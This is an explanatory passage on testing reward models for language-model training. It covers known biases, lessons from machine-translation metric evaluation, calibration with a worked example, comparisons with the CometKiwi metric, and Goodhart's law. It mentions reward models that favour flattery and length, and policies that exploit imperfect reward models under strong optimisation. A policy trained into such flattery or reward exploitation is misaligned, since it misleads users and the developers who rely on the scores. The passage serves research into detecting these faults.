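Developers can start with checks that take less work. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models for specific faults. They still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as new ones such as a preference for particular models' styles. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for possible faults and produced six candidates from only 50 pairs of answers. Checks like these can show that a fault remains, but passing them rules out only the faults they test for.

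### What translation researchers learned about testing metrics

Researchers in machine translation and text generation have long used automatic metrics, programs that score text in place of human raters, and have tested them by comparing their scores with human ratings. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models do much the same job, and that the people who build them have largely ignored what those researchers learned.

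Translation researchers distinguish between ranking whole systems correctly and ranking individual outputs correctly, because a metric can be good at one and poor at the other. Frick and colleagues' results suggest that ranking individual outputs matters more for reward models. Accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor of how well people liked the trained policy, while the ability to rank the 20 chatbots in their data had almost no relation to it. Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 test whether a reward model can pick the best individual answer, so Gehrmann seems wrong, by his own definition, to say they are closer to a test of whole systems. He is right, though, that most of them ignore calibration.

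A reward model is well calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 80% of the time when the model predicts 80%. To check this, one can group pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's prediction with human votes. Suppose a model predicts 95% for a group of pairs, but people agree with it only 80% of the time. If every pair has the same 80/20 split, no model could be more accurate on those pairs. But a prediction of 95% corresponds to a score gap of 2.9, while the votes support a gap of only 1.4. The error makes no difference to best-of-N, but under PPO it makes the policy favour those answers about twice as strongly as it should. Any of the tests that collect several votes per pair could report calibration without collecting more votes.

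Gehrmann also shows why a test needs specialised systems for comparison. The designers of a multilingual version of RewardBench had concluded from its hard translation pairs that reward models needed more sophisticated mechanisms. He ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with only 550 million parameters, on the same pairs:

| Accuracy (%) | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
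|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

The old metric was the best for translations into Chinese and nearly matched the best for translations into German, but it was well behind for translations into English. A poor result for general reward models may therefore mean only that nobody has combined them with existing tools.

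In a second experiment, two reasoning models judging whether summaries were faithful to their sources agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. A dedicated metric matched the human ratings better than either model did. Language-model judges therefore need to be checked against people, as Luo and colleagues did, even when the judges agree with each other.

Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law as a reason to keep the models that judge a policy separate from those that train it. He also considers a reward model that nobody can exploit "likely impossible". If so, no test could show that reward modelling is solved against unlimited optimisation. A test of whether it is solved in the most demanding sense needs a limit on optimisation set in advance, such as a maximum KL divergence for the policy or a fixed number of candidates for the search.
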